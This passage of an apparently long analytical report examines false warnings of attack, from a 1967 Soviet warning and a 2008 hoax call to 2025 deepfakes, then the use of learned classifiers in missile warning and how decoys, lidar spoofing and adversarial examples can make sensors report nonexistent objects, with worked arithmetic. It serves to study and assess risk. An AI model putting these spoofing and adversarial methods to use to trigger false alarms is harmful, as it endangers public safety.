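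The call was almost certainly a hoax. The case against Sheikh is weaker, because it depends on unnamed investigators, and Pakistan's military spokesman said he could not believe that the army chief had taken such a call. The newspaper's reports also seem to conflict. About a week after the call, it reported that the source was still unknown and that some senior officials blamed someone in the Indian ministry. It later reported that investigators had identified the source within hours and raided the jail the next morning. The agencies may have kept their findings to themselves, since they marked the file secret. Sheikh is the most likely culprit, and his reported aim was to raise tension between India and Pakistan.

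### A news story and a hacked news agency, 2016 and 2017

The fake news story of 2016 had a much smaller effect. The website AWDnews claimed that Moshe Ya'alon, whom it called Israel's defence minister, had threatened to destroy Pakistan in a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, answered on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", according to NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences*. Ya'alon was no longer in office, so a quick check should have raised doubts.

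Pakistan's only known response was Asif's tweet. Israel's defence ministry said Ya'alon had never made the threat and called the reports "entirely false", according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016).

Someone clearly invented the threat, but it is harder to say why. Reuters' *How Iran Spreads Disinformation Around The World* (2018) traced AWDnews to a network of more than 70 websites that spread Iranian propaganda in 15 countries. All of them were linked to an online agency that gives Tehran as its headquarters. Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government was behind the sites. Asif learned of the connection only when Reuters reporters contacted him. The National reported that Twitter accounts connected to Iran had shared links to AWDnews nearly 330,000 times.

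That volume suggests a routine propaganda operation that happened to fool a minister. The site received only about 12,000 visitors a month, and its operators could hardly have expected Asif to be one of them. If Iran was responsible, it was a third party to any quarrel between Israel and Pakistan, but there is no sign that anyone planned a nuclear crisis.

The hack of Qatar's state news agency had far larger consequences, although it did not involve a false attack warning. Early on 24 May 2017, someone posted a false report on the agency's website that Qatar's ruler had called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas. The invented remarks later appeared on the agency's YouTube channel and on government Twitter feeds. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt immediately banned Qatari media. In early June they broke off relations with Qatar and imposed a boycott. Saudi Arabia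 also closed Qatar's only land border, but the dispute did not become a war.

By Qatar's account, it sent alerts within 45 minutes saying the remarks were false, but Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting them. The four governments seem unlikely to have been deceived. Their feud with Qatar had last flared up in 2013, and *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the remarks a pretext.

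American officials gave two accounts of who did it. In June, US investigators believed that Russian hackers had planted the report, according to a CNN story quoted by Snopes (2017). In July, US intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior UAE officials had discussed the plan the day before the hack. Both accounts could be true, because it was unclear whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else, according to the Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, which carried the Post's report. The UAE's foreign affairs minister denied any part in it, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017).

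If the US officials were right, one of the governments that punished Qatar for the remarks had arranged their publication. A quick denial does little to stop someone who already knows the report is false and wants a quarrel.

### Fabricated audio and video

None of these instigators needed AI, but AI has made it much easier to impersonate a foreign minister. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes how someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. This was a more sophisticated version of the 2008 trick, but nobody received a false threat.

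*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), a Foreign Affairs article by a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two ways false information could set off a nuclear war. An AI system interpreting early-warning data might report an attack that does not exist, and officials might trust it. Or a *deepfake*, a convincing fabricated video, image or recording, might reach a leader through social media or the news and affect how that leader understands a real event. For example, a president who had just seen a fake video might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

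Dumbacher expects officials to check a warning by comparing satellite data with foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and news reports, some of which might be fake. She also points out that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

Her real examples are less alarming than the scenario. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023 another fake persuaded some people that President Putin had interrupted state television to announce full mobilisation. The second was a kind of war alarm, but no government mistook either fake for an attack. Asif's tweet is better evidence for one part of her argument, that senior officials sometimes act on false material they find online. But it falls well short of showing that AI can already deceive leaders into seeing an attack,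 as the article claims.

Fabricated material may be more dangerous when it adds to other evidence than when it stands alone. Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) reports on a workshop that examined this possibility. Participants assumed that no commander would launch because of social media posts alone, although the report concedes that this may be wrong. But posts might change an assessment from "no attack" to "possible attack" when the sensor data were already ambiguous. The risk is greater for a country with few sensors of its own. North Korea has no long-range sensors, so its officials might see the first sign of an approaching attack on Twitter or Facebook.

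The report counts six occasions between August 2017 and January 2018 when social media played a part in Asian disputes that might have become nuclear. In three, the posts were about signs that the United States might be preparing to attack North Korea. In the others, social media spread false alarms of an imminent nuclear attack, and frightened people hid under tables. The United States and North Korea were exchanging nuclear threats during those months, so people would have been receptive to a forged warning.

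In October 2022 a government also made a false warning itself, when Russia's defence minister telephoned NATO counterparts to say that Ukraine planned to use a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. According to AFP's *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022), a Russian general said the work was in its final stage and that Ukraine intended to blame Russia for the explosion, which amounted to accusing Ukraine of planning a false flag.

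*Introduction* (Drollette, 2026), the opening article of an issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarises the scholar Polina Sinovets's argument that the allegation was phony and that Putin used deepfakes to promote it. She thinks he wanted a justification ready in case he used a tactical nuclear weapon, and hoped to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. If she is right, Russia wanted its opponents to hold back rather than strike. Her account fits the military situation, as CSIS's *Six Days in October* notes that the accusation followed two months of Russian setbacks.

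Fabrications also circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The Lowy Institute describes the two nuclear-armed rivals watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths", and mentions early claims that Pakistani military assets had been destroyed. The fabrications must have made the battle harder to follow. But the fighting began after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and false claims about losses are not false warnings of a new attack.

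A clip that spread the following month, after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, came closer. It showed Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian general, saying that Pakistan had promised to retaliate against Israel with nuclear weapons on Iran's behalf. Posts on X similarly claimed that Pakistan had told Washington it would use nuclear weapons to defend Iran. According to Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled*, viewers noticed an AI video generator's watermark on the clip only after it had gone viral.

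Pakistan's foreign minister denied the story in the Senate. So did Khawaja Asif, who was again defence minister and had believed the false AWDnews story nine years earlier. The newspaper reports no military response and blames unnamed "adversarial networks" without identifying who made the clip. Its case that the clip was fake deserves some caution, because Pakistan's government badly wanted to be rid of the story.

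Even a careful investigation can leave doubt about who was responsible. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) judged that an Israeli government body or a close contractor had most likely run a covert online campaign around the same war. That campaign was aimed at Iran's government and did not try to raise a false alarm of attack.

### Private messages and public fakes

The table compares the four older cases with the clip of June 2025.

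| Case | Channel | Furthest known response | Was the instigator a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1967 | Soviet officials, by three routes | Mobilisation, followed by war | Yes, but it probably did not want a war |
| Pakistan, 2008 | Telephone call to the president | Air force on highest alert for about a day | Probably (a jailed militant) |
| Pakistan and Israel, 2016 | News website | A reminder of nuclear weapons on Twitter | Probably (a network linked to Tehran) |
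| Qatar, 2017 | Hacked state news agency | Broken relations and a boycott | No, if US officials are right about the UAE |
| Pakistan and Israel, 2025 | Video clip and posts on X | Public denials | Unknown |

Both military responses came after a government received a private message from someone it had reason to take seriously. This is probably because the accused country can see a public fake and deny it, as Israel did in 2016 and Pakistan in 2025. In 2008, by contrast, India did not know what Mukherjee had supposedly said until Rice telephoned him. The fake that led to the boycott of Qatar is the exception among the public ones, and its audience probably wanted a reason to act.

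Five cases are too few to settle this, and timing may matter as much as the channel. The warning to Egypt and the call to Zardari both described something the recipient already feared. The warning came after weeks of fighting on the Syrian border, and the call came during the attacks on Mumbai.

Third parties probably instigated three of the five cases, but the Soviet Union is the only one whose identity is certain. The prisoner is the only instigator who probably wanted to push two nuclear states towards war. His call depended on a few aides skipping a procedure, and Pakistan later tightened its rules for such calls.

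The list is probably incomplete in a way that could mislead. A hoax call that a switchboard stops rarely becomes news, and the attempted calls to Rice and Mukherjee are known mainly because the call to Zardari succeeded. Any deception that nobody discovered would also be missing, because it would look like an ordinary misunderstanding.

Nobody in the five cases sent a false signal to a radar or satellite, or attacked a learned classifier. Armies often deceive sensors with decoys and jamming in ordinary warfare, but usually to protect their own forces or make the enemy waste ammunition. Someone faking a missile attack would have to deceive equipment as well as people.

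## How far do warning systems rely on learned classifiers today?

As far as the public record shows, American missile-warning equipment still runs mostly on rules that people wrote. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the current systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and operators interpreting the results. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network in 2023, noted that nuclear command systems already contained a form of AI that follows fixed rules. Nuclear-armed states were then looking into *deep learning*, a way of building learned classifiers and other programs from layers of artificial neurons. The US military has since paid for at least one learned classifier for missile warning, though it does not appear to have announced whether crews are using it.

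### A filter for false missile tracks

The program is called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force article, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only about five real events a month. That seems low during the war in Ukraine, so the Space Force may be counting more narrowly.

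The filter uses dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real events. At that rate, crews would see about 1,300 false tracks a month, and the number of false tracks for each real one would fall from 1,200 to about 240.

The filter discarded no real events in the trial, but the trial may have included too few to show that such errors are rare. If it had the same mix of events as an ordinary month, only about 83 of its 100,000 tracks were real. A filter that wrongly discarded 3% of real events would still have about an 8% chance of keeping all 83. The engineers may have used a larger share of real tracks, which would make the result stronger. The trial also used past events, so it gives little idea of how the filter would handle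 one designed to look like a missile. An opponent would have one more check to pass, but a fake that passed it would appear on a screen with far fewer other tracks.

It isn't clear whether operators would still see the tracks that the filter rejects. Sodders describes fewer false events reaching them. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in early 2024 that the system would mark a doubtful track and still show it to the operator. In that case, the operator could overrule the filter. Stengel also said that engineers would add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

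The project had a budget of $5.4 million, and the Space Force expected to accept the filter for operational use by March 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that it would enter use that year. No later announcement seems to confirm that it did. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes it as software Northrop was developing in 2024, and the company's undated web page *Ground Systems* calls it a "concept" and puts the reduction in false tracks at 70%. The filter may well be in service, since militaries do not announce every software update, but the public evidence shows only that it was funded and passed a trial.

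### New software, new satellites and missile defence

The Space Force is also replacing the whole ground system that processes data from its warning satellites. The new system is called FORGE. According to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the round-the-clock national watch, was due to get FORGE by early 2027, according to an official article, Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*.

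Space Systems Command promised more accuracy and faster development when it announced the 2025 delivery, but did not mention AI or machine learning. Automated software need not learn from examples, so FORGE is not evidence that a learned classifier is in use. But its open design lets developers add applications, and they could later add a learned classifier without much publicity.

Officials want FORGE to combine satellite data with ground radar reports so that crews can quickly match a hot plume to an object in flight. This should help crews dismiss an alarm that only one sensor supports. But if one program matches the data before anyone sees the separate reports, an error in that program could make independent sensors appear to agree.

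The Space Force is also changing its missile warning satellites. In September 2026 it retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that began in 1970 (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), and it plans to add many smaller satellites in lower orbits. Aerospace America reported in 2026 that the Space Development Agency, which buys the satellites in the lowest orbits, had delivered 63 and had expanded its plans to 190. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) urged the agency to be more realistic about the risks to delivery. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 2025 that the first launch of a separate group, in medium orbits, had slipped to spring 2027.

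More satellites will strengthen the case for machine learning, because they will produce more data than people can examine by hand. More sensitive sensors can also add to the work because, as Stengel pointed out, they produce more false tracks.

The clearest case of machine learning already being used on this kind of data is in intelligence. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Using AI to Aid GEOINT Analysis*, a squadron at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center uses it to detect and track objects in infrared satellite data. The squadron produces intelligence for other agencies rather than raising alarms, but its work could still influence what officials expect to see.

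Most of the AI intended for missile defence is not yet in use. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI tools that would combine scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of missile threats (Peck 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). It acknowledged that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats current. Plans for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, also include AI. Space Systems Command intends to demonstrate interceptors in space by 2028 and wants AI integrated with them. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior officers saw a key role for AI in command and control.

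| Task | US programme | Public status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering satellite tracks | False Track Reduction | Funded and tested on recorded data; no confirmation of use |
| Processing satellite data | FORGE | In use at one squadron since September 2025; no announced machine learning |
| Producing intelligence from infrared data | Tools at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center | In use, for reports and not for alarms |
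| Combining data on missile threats | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Requested from industry in September 2026 |
| Telling decoys from missiles | New sensors, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* | Requested in February 2026; demonstration in orbit planned within two years |
| Commanding missile defences | Golden Dome | Planned |

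### Russia and China

Much less is public about Russia, where the best-known example of automation is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system from the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked once somebody had switched it on. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

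Perimeter was highly automated, but it followed fixed steps and responded to explosions, which are much harder to fake than a report of approaching missiles. Anyone trying to trigger it would have had to fake the signs of a nuclear explosion on several kinds of instrument and cut off communication with the leadership, and the officer would still have had to decide to fire. Whether Russia's present satellites and radars use learned classifiers is not publicly known.

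*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) makes a much broader claim, that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying AI systems designed to shorten the time between detection and decision. Its evidence on Russia concerns hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which could leave Russia's opponents with less time but are not evidence about the software in Russian warning centres.

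China has been building early-warning satellites and radars, and the Pentagon expects it to move towards launch on warning. The most useful public evidence on AI comes from a study, cited in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer 2026), that examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military and found none for nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence about what the military asks for openly, but published requests would not include a secret project, and a program that sorts satellite detections might not be counted as one for nuclear decisions.

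Singer also describes a Chinese military network that uses AI to combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Nazir and Imtiaz, citing a report by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, say that China is putting AI into warship management and threat evaluation. They attribute very similar projects to India, citing the same report, so the passage is weak evidence for any specific claim about China. None of these Chinese projects is a nuclear warning system.

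### Weapons that fire within seconds

Conventional defences often have far less time than nuclear warning crews. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until the missile is about 28 kilometres away, because the Earth's curve hides it. At 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, the missile then arrives in about 90 seconds. A missile three times as fast arrives in about 30 seconds.

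Navies therefore automated the last line of defence long before deep learning. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. The Patriot air defence system also has an automatic mode, but its classifier can contribute to a mistake even when people make the final decision. One of the friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 was a Tornado jet. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the very broad criteria for that category. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

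Engineers had written those criteria by hand, so the case shows that a classifier can be dangerous without machine learning. It's hard to say how much the current Patriot or naval defences rely on machine learning, because manufacturers publish little about how these systems identify targets.

More information is public about learned classifiers in counter-drone weapons. Small drones are slow and can look like birds on radar, so simple rules about speed and height work badly. DroneShield, an Australian manufacturer, advertises AI that recognises drones from their radio signals and from camera images. The output of such classifiers may go to a person, a jammer or a gun, depending on the system and its settings. Camera-based drone detectors are probably the systems in this section most similar to the civilian image classifiers that researchers have learned to fool.

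Conventional defences are probably more exposed to deception than nuclear warning. A junior crew or the machine itself can open fire, whereas a nuclear launch needs the president's authorization. The decision to fire may also rest on a single radar or camera. Opponents encounter these systems constantly, in wars and on patrols, and can see how they react. Singer describes Chinese war games about how to "break intelligence", in which each side uses its AI to distort what the other side's AI perceives, so at least one large military is preparing to attack its opponents' AI.

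Frequent use should make ordinary errors in conventional systems easier to find and correct. A counter-drone classifier can learn from thousands of real drones, while a nuclear warning classifier has few real launches and no real nuclear attack to learn from. Deceiving a conventional system also usually has much less serious consequences, such as a wasted interceptor or a lost aircraft, although shooting down a rival's airliner during a crisis could start a war without any warning of a nuclear attack.

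### Does AI matter if a person still decides?

Singer thinks governments will keep AI away from launch decisions for political reasons as much as technical ones. Leaders do not like giving up power, and a decision to use nuclear weapons is the most important they could make. In China that authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Militaries also have little to gain, because AI is most useful for finding moving targets and striking them repeatedly, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. Singer adds that an AI involved in launch decisions would have to resist deliberate manipulation of its inputs, which has proved very difficult.

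This is a strong argument against the idea of a machine that decides to launch, but a much weaker one against the possibility of an induced false alarm, which works by misleading the person who decides. Nazir and Imtiaz point out that the American and Chinese presidents' 2024 agreement on human control covered the launch decision but not the systems that inform it. They imagine an official who receives an AI assessment that a launch is 94% probable and cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Petrov, by contrast, knew how his satellites worked and that they could fail.

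Singer also expects AI to make war more likely through deception and miscalculation, and by giving leaders less time to decide. The two positions differ mainly on how much influence the software has before a president hears anything, which depends heavily on how engineers design it. In the fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, a modernised system no longer lets the operator check an alarm against the raw sensor data, as he usually did. The filter that Stengel described would leave the operator more able to question an alarm.

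AI at this stage could also prevent false alarms. Agahi suggests using it to spot unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. Such a program might have caught the random 2s of June 1980 before they reached a command post.

### What secrecy hides

Governments do not disclose which classifiers, training data or thresholds their warning systems use, so outsiders argue mostly by analogy with civilian models. Saltini, for example, warns that an opponent could exploit flaws in a deep learning model to cause false identifications in a nuclear detection system. This weakness is well established for deep learning in general, but she does not cite a test on a real warning classifier.

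The analogy may exaggerate the danger in one respect. A researcher attacking an image classifier can often change any pixel, but the American filter uses measurements such as speed and altitude. An opponent who cannot get into the computers would have to create a physical event or a false signal that produces the right measurements.

In another respect, warning classifiers may be less reliable than the analogy with civilian ones suggests. Civilian classifiers often learn from millions of real examples, but missile launches are rare, so Falcone and colleagues expect engineers to rely on simulations based on intelligence about foreign weapons. If the intelligence is wrong, the classifier learns the wrong patterns. One trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. There are too few real launches for testing to reveal all of these errors.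 Governments may have secretly tested their classifiers against inputs designed to fool them, but a government that found a serious weakness would have good reason not to publish it.

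## How can a sensor or its classifier be made to report an attack that is not happening?

Someone who wants a false report but cannot break into the warning system's computers has three main options. A *decoy* is a real object built to resemble a weapon to the sensor. *Sensor spoofing* feeds the sensor a signal indicating an object that does not exist. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a classifier err, often through a change that a person would not notice or would dismiss. Most published tests involve self-driving cars, photographs or radio recordings, so applying their results to missile warning requires care.

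### Decoys

A decoy can deceive people as well as machines because the sensor is working properly. If someone launches a real rocket as a decoy, a radar receives real echoes and measures the rocket's speed and altitude correctly. An officer who distrusts the classifier and checks the raw data will find the same rocket. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 was in effect an accidental decoy.

A decoy, however, has to look right to every sensor that observes it. An inflatable tank may fool an ordinary camera but be too cold to fool an infrared one. To imitate a ballistic missile to both a satellite and a radar, a decoy needs a hot exhaust and a long flight through space. Such a decoy is more or less a ballistic missile without a warhead. Few third parties own one, and its flight path would show where it came from.

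### Spoofed signals

Researchers have studied spoofing closely in *lidar*, a sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. The lidar sends out a laser pulse, times the reflection and calculates the distance as *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the pulse's round-trip time. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has come from about 30 metres away.

An ordinary lidar can't distinguish its own echoes from other light that arrives while its receiver is on, according to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026). A pulse from someone else's laser that arrives at the right moment therefore produces a false point, for example 30 metres away where there is nothing. If enough false points form the right shape, a car's classifier may report a vehicle.

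Researchers can now inject far more false points into lidar data than they could a few years ago. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2020 study that used 140 false points, a 2023 study that injected 4,200 and a 2025 study that injected 16,000. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), researchers found in 2019 that learned object detection made lidar harder to spoof. They then designed the false points to exploit the classifier as well, and reported a 75% success rate. This attack, which combined spoofing with an adversarial example, made a false obstacle appear 2 to 8 metres in front of the car, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

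Spoofing a moving car is still difficult. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that the attacker has to aim precisely, match the timing of the sensor's scan and keep doing both. Knowing the scan pattern in advance also helps. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes false points that make a vehicle misjudge its own position, assumes that the attacker knows it. The attack may work less well against newer lidars, which randomise the timing of their pulses or mark each pulse so that they can recognise its echo.

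An attacker can sometimes fool a lidar without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary mirrors can redirect a lidar's own beam and make objects appear or disappear. Checking the car's camera images should expose a false object, because it doesn't appear in them. But cameras often miss real objects in poor light, so a car that ignored everything its camera couldn't confirm would ignore some real obstacles too.

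### Adversarial examples and the arithmetic of small changes

The simplest learned classifier multiplies each input by a number called a *weight* and adds up the results. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the score is

*w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why such a score can be easy to shift. Suppose that an attacker can change each input by at most a small amount, ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

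ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The largest possible shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. For an image with 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.02, that is 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.

A *logistic* classifier converts a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of −1 gives 27%, and a score of +1 gives 73%. If the system raises an alarm at 70%, the attacker has turned a harmless event into an alarm by moving the score from −1 to +1, changing each input by no more than 0.02.

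Random noise of the same size would barely shift the classifier's output, because the positive and negative contributions would mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the shift the attacker achieved. A classifier can therefore cope with years of ordinary sensor noise and still fail against noise designed to fool it.

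Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*, tested a network that turns a radio recording into a picture of frequency against time and looks for signals in it. Some of the researchers work for a unit of the Chinese military. With full knowledge of the network, the researchers altered the recordings by an amount equal to less than 3% of the original energy. The network's mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.815 to 0.534. Random noise within the same limits had essentially no effect.

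The researchers were trying to hide signals, but the attack seems to have produced false detections too. Before the attack, the network found 78% of the real signals, and 81% of its reports were correct. Afterwards, it found 53%, and 51% of its reports were correct. For every 100 real signals, that is about 18 false reports before the attack and 52 after. Some of these may be real signals that the network put in the wrong place, which this kind of scoring usually counts as both a miss and a false report.

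Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear argument on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible, but people could still read such digits.

The formula is exact only for simple classifiers like this one. Deep networks are also vulnerable, but tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict the assumption that these networks behave linearly around each input. The worked example can help build intuition about a deep network, but it won't predict how far a particular score will move.

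Some of the 2014 experiments started with no real object, which is closer to an induced false alarm. When the researchers fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it reported a digit with over 50% probability in 98% of them, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 93%. This was partly because the network had to choose one of ten digits. The error rate fell to 68% when it could reject all ten. In a test on colour pictures, the researchers adjusted random noise in one calculated step to make a network report an aeroplane, the hardest of the ten categories to fake. This worked about 25% of the time.

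These networks are old, and the researchers could train one to reject plain random noise completely, though it still accepted noise designed to fool it. A person would immediately dismiss all of these images, but could not do so if they saw only the classifier's output, like the operator in Falcone and colleagues' scenario.

*Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is about monitoring civilian nuclear sites. It describes a classifier that looked for the curved cooling towers found at many power stations. A nearly invisible change to a picture of a tower made the classifier stop reporting one. A similar change seems to have made it report a tower in a picture that it had correctly rejected. The researchers altered the digital images directly, so the example does not show that anyone could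 fool the classifier by changing something in front of a camera.

### Fewer inputs, and inputs that depend on each other

This attack is much weaker against a classifier with few inputs. The American filter for false missile tracks uses dozens of features, while an image classifier uses thousands of pixels. Suppose a classifier has 40 inputs, with weights large enough for ordinary events to produce the same spread of scores as in the example above. If the inputs vary independently, the average weight is about 0.16, and the same ε can shift the score by at most about 0.13. That raises the probability from 27% to 29%. To reach 73%, the attacker would have to change every input by about 16 times as much, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

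Physics further limits what an attacker can do. Someone altering a digital image can change each pixel independently, but a real rocket's speed and altitude depend on each other and on where the rocket was a moment earlier. The change that would raise the classifier's score most may therefore describe a flight that no object could make. An attacker working from outside the computers has to choose among physically possible flights, and the best of these may not raise the score much.

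A classifier with few inputs may still be vulnerable, because the arithmetic above limits only what small changes can do, and an attacker may not need to keep the change small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that linear models give more extreme scores to inputs that lie far from their training examples. For a missile classifier, which has few real launches to learn from, such inputs could include many unusual but harmless events. An opponent who found and staged one would be using something between a decoy and an adversarial example.

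### Is it harder to hide an object or to invent one?

Most of this research is about hiding things from detection. Wendt's 2022 Sandia position paper, *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, classes adversarial examples as "evasion" attacks. He found little evidence that anyone was using them openly at the time, but expected them to become common soon. To cause a false alarm, an attacker must instead make the system detect something that isn't there, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether this is easier than evasion.

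*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that creating a false traffic sign was easier than hiding a real one. The researchers first tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four recent car models by sticking printed patterns from three earlier studies on the signs and driving past. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns on publicly available models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 failed every time. The other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, worked every time. The success rate was under 7%, compared with an average of about 52% in the original studies.

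One reason may be that three of the four cars remembered signs. If the camera recognised a sign for as little as one second, the system kept it in memory until the car had passed that spot, even if the researchers hid the sign for a minute. Suppose the system checks for a sign *m* separate times, and an attack has a probability *x* of working each time. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time, which has probability *x*ᵐ. To create a false sign, it has to work at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. If *x* is 50% and there are five checks, hiding works about 3% of the time and creating about 97%.

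Wang and colleagues then applied this reasoning to measurements of how academic models responded to printed stop signs. With one earlier study's methods, hiding a real sign worked better than creating a false one at any single look. Once the researchers allowed for memory, creating a false sign was clearly easier. These rates are calculated, because the researchers did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

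Zhang, Panse and colleagues got the opposite result for lidar. They altered recordings from self-driving cars by computer, within limits that earlier hardware tests had established, and ran nine detection programs on the altered data. Depending on the program and settings, attempts to make the software detect a false car succeeded 7% to 54% of the time, while attempts to hide a real car succeeded 50% to 100% of the time.

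| Test | Hiding a real object | Creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, attacker knows the model (Wang and colleagues) | 45% | 88% |
| Traffic signs, attacker does not know the model (Wang and colleagues) | 12% | 64% |
| Cars in altered lidar data (Zhang, Panse and colleagues) | 50–100% | 7–54% |

Newer lidars probably widen the gap in difficulty between faking an object and hiding one. Random timing and marked pulses make it hard to inject a chosen shape, but an attacker can still hide an object by flooding the receiver with light, as *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports. Flooding is easier because the attacker only has to drown out the real echoes, not create believable fake ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that these safeguards don't prevent failures as serious as missing a pedestrian.

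The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. The traffic sign system acts on a single recognition, so an attacker who creates a sign gets several chances. If a system required five detections in a row before reporting anything, a false object would have to succeed at all five, and the 3% and 97% would change places. Which is harder therefore depends a great deal on how the system combines repeated observations. A rule that is easy to trigger, like a low threshold, helps someone trying to cause a false alarm. (The real numbers would be less extreme, because an attack that works at one look will often work at the next. The cars' results were all or nothing.)

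In the lidar study, the classifiers that performed best on ordinary data were generally better at finding hidden cars but more likely to accept false ones. One of the strongest accepted up to 54% of the false cars, while the weakest accepted at most 32%. The researchers trace the higher acceptance to a common training method, in which engineers copy cars from one recording and paste them into another. A false car looks much like one of these pasted cars, so the classifier may have learned to accept it.

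A high confidence threshold would not have removed the problem, because in most of the programs at least a fifth of the accepted false cars scored above 0.7. Adding a camera did not help much either. A program that combined lidar with camera images accepted up to 37% of the false cars, about the same as several lidar-only programs, even though the attack altered only the lidar data. Two sensors may offer little protection if one program combines their data without requiring them to agree.

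### RAND's study of what would work in practice

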